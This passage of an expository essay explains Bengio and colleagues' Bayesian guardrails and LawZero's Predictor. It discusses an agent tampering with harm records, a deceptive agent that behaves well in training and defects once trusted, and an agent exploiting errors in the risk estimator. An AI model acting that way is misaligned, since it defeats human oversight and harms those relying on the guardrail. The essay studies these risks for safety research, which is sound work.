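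These results support the sceptics' claim that heeding improbable hypotheses leads to paralysis, at least in this problem. A 95% guarantee with 1,024 equally probable hypotheses would have required a very cautious setting, with α below 0.00005. But the experiment doesn't show that a small ensemble would have done as well as the posterior average, because every guardrail used the exact posterior except one that was given the true hypothesis.

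The experiment also showed a limit of checking one action at a time. Even the guardrail that knew the true hypothesis allowed many explosions when the permitted risk was 10% per action, because the risk accumulates across actions. The chance of at least one explosion is 93% over 25 actions with a 10% risk each.

### Real harm and recorded harm

A version of the coin problem also affects the harm bounds. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with a rival that predicts when harm is recorded. As long as the recording system works, the two fit the data equally well, so their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data will favour the rival.

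With a small enough α, both theories will probably stay in the top set until the recording system fails. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper. In an ordinary ensemble trained on the records, every member might learn to predict recorded harm, and then none would predict harm from tampering.

The posterior keeps both the useful theory about real harm and the paralysing one about human understanding because the data contradict neither. A lower α admits both and a higher α may exclude both, so a threshold alone cannot separate them. The sceptics argued more generally that a system that avoids everything that might count as harm would be safe but useless, and that it is hard to specify a set of definitions of harm that includes the right one and still lets the system act. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to demonstrate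 harmless behaviour, which would provide evidence against overcautious theories.

### What an ensemble cannot guarantee

A guardrail could apply the same rule to an ensemble by taking the highest harm estimate among five networks. This may be a sensible precaution, but the proofs no longer apply, because they require a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, a prior probability for each, and exact updates as data arrive. The ensemble is only five networks, with no probabilities attached. Without knowing how probable an omitted hypothesis is, nobody can set α or β to include it.

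The argument that the true hypothesis is unlikely to lose much probability also fails for a small ensemble. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that gave the data a nonzero probability is never ruled out, and it can recover when new evidence favours it. But if no member of an ensemble has learned the intended rule, reweighting the members can't recover it. Retraining might find the rule, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

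Exact posterior samples would fix only part of this problem. If the true theory has 4% of the posterior, five exact samples will miss it 82% of the time. To keep the guarantee, a sampler would need either enough draws to make a miss unlikely or a way to search directly for probable theories that predict harm. Bengio and colleagues propose training networks to do that search, which they list as an open problem. They also warn that the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit mistakes in the network that estimates risk.

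### Hypotheses that deceive

The posterior may also contain deceptive hypotheses, such as a program that simulates an agent with its own goal. The agent predicts correctly throughout training so that people will rely on it, then gives a false answer when that would serve its goal. Until then, the program fits the data as well as the truth does, so training data do not reduce its probability relative to the truth. Critics of the imitation theorem argued that it might even have a higher prior than the truth, because almost any simple goal gives such an agent a reason to behave well during training, whereas an honest program may need a long description of what people want.

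The imitation agent has some protection against this, because it acts by itself only when every policy in the top set agrees. Suppose a deceptive policy has 90% of the posterior and the true policy has 10%. At the critical moment, the deceptive policy assigns probability 0.99 to a harmful action and 0.01 to a safe one, and the true policy assigns the reverse.

| Method | Probability of the harmful action | Probability of asking for help |
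|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 0.89 | 0 |
| Lowest probability in the top set | 0.01 | 0.98 |

If the agent asks and the demonstrator chooses the safe action, the deceptive policy's probability falls from 90% to about 8%. A deceptive policy can cause an unnecessary request, but not a harmful action as long as the true policy is in the set. The Bayesian average instead follows the deceptive policy. An ensemble of five exact posterior samples would, more often than not, contain only deceptive policies, and its members would then agree.

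The critics accepted the logic but doubted that anyone could use it with neural networks. Gradient descent keeps one network instead of tracking many hypotheses, so there is no honest hypothesis whose predictions could be compared with a deceptive network's. Others suggested that training from many random starts might supply the most probable hypotheses. The critics replied that separate runs tend to be highly correlated, and probably more so in larger networks. Extra runs provide no protection if they all find the same deceptive network.

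Another suggestion was to train a predictor on artificial worlds drawn from a prior, as developers do with prior-data fitted networks, and to let it abstain when unsure. If the real world were another draw from that prior, a deceptive network could not tell when training had ended. The critics thought this assumption unrealistic, because a useful system would have access to information, such as current news, from which it could tell whether people had started to use it.

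In the 2024 dispute, one defender of Bengio's proposal agreed that a posterior over agents need not favour honest ones. He replied that the proposal calls for a model that predicts the world and is not an agent.

### LawZero's predictor

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, in 2025 to develop this kind of system, which he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the design that year, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives it a more formal basis. The core of the design is a network called the Predictor, which estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true.

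Two features of the training are meant to stop the Predictor from learning the wrong rule. First, a separate process rewrites the data so that most text is recorded as a claim someone made. The Predictor learns that "the author wrote X" is a fact and treats X as a hypothesis to weigh against other evidence. This is meant to keep it from learning to predict what a person would say instead of what is true, since the two often match in ordinary text. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so that the Predictor has no incentive to influence events.

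The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by training loss and define R as the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, under the random distribution from which training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the theorem doesn't provide real ones.

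Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require a Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If a plan needed 20 separate misjudgements, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But misgeneralised networks do not make independent mistakes. A network that had learned to predict what people would believe could make all 20 by following that single rule. The theorem allows for this, since R would then be larger, but a small R therefore has to be established for a given network design.

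They also argue that C should be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. This argument addresses a predictor that learns to pursue its own goals. It is less reassuring about a proxy that is simply easier to learn, because CoinRun agents learned to run right even though training never rewarded them for missing the coin.

The Predictor is a guardrail for other systems. It compares the *log-odds* of harm, log[p/(1 − p)], if a system acts with the log-odds if it abstains. On this scale, a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 is larger than a rise from 1% to 2%, so the guardrail can respond to very small risks. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the Predictor as part of a safety system that would also include independent verification and operational controls.

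This guardrail uses the posterior probability of harm instead of the estimate from the most cautious plausible theory. It is therefore less likely to block everything, but it lacks the protection of the 2024 bounds. In the four-theory example, it would start from the average of 4% instead of theory C's 90%.

LawZero's Predictor outputs an average directly, so it does not need to store thousands of networks. It can also use a second component, the Explainer, to propose relevant statements, whose probabilities the Predictor then evaluates. In his 2023 talk, Bengio said he prefers learned samplers to the usual methods, which move through the posterior in small steps and can stay near one peak for a very long time. He argued that a network that has found three peaks in a regular pattern might predict where a fourth is. If this works, it could find rules that both HMC chains and separate training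 runs miss, though it would help less if the missing rule had nothing in common with those already found.

The 2026 guarantee is relative to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that the exact posterior would make the guardrail safe enough, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise every relevant hazard. They argue that hypotheses able to sustain a complicated harmful plan should have little probability under a broad prior, and they answer the objection about deceptive hypotheses in the same way. If that is wrong, a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would reproduce the posterior's errors.
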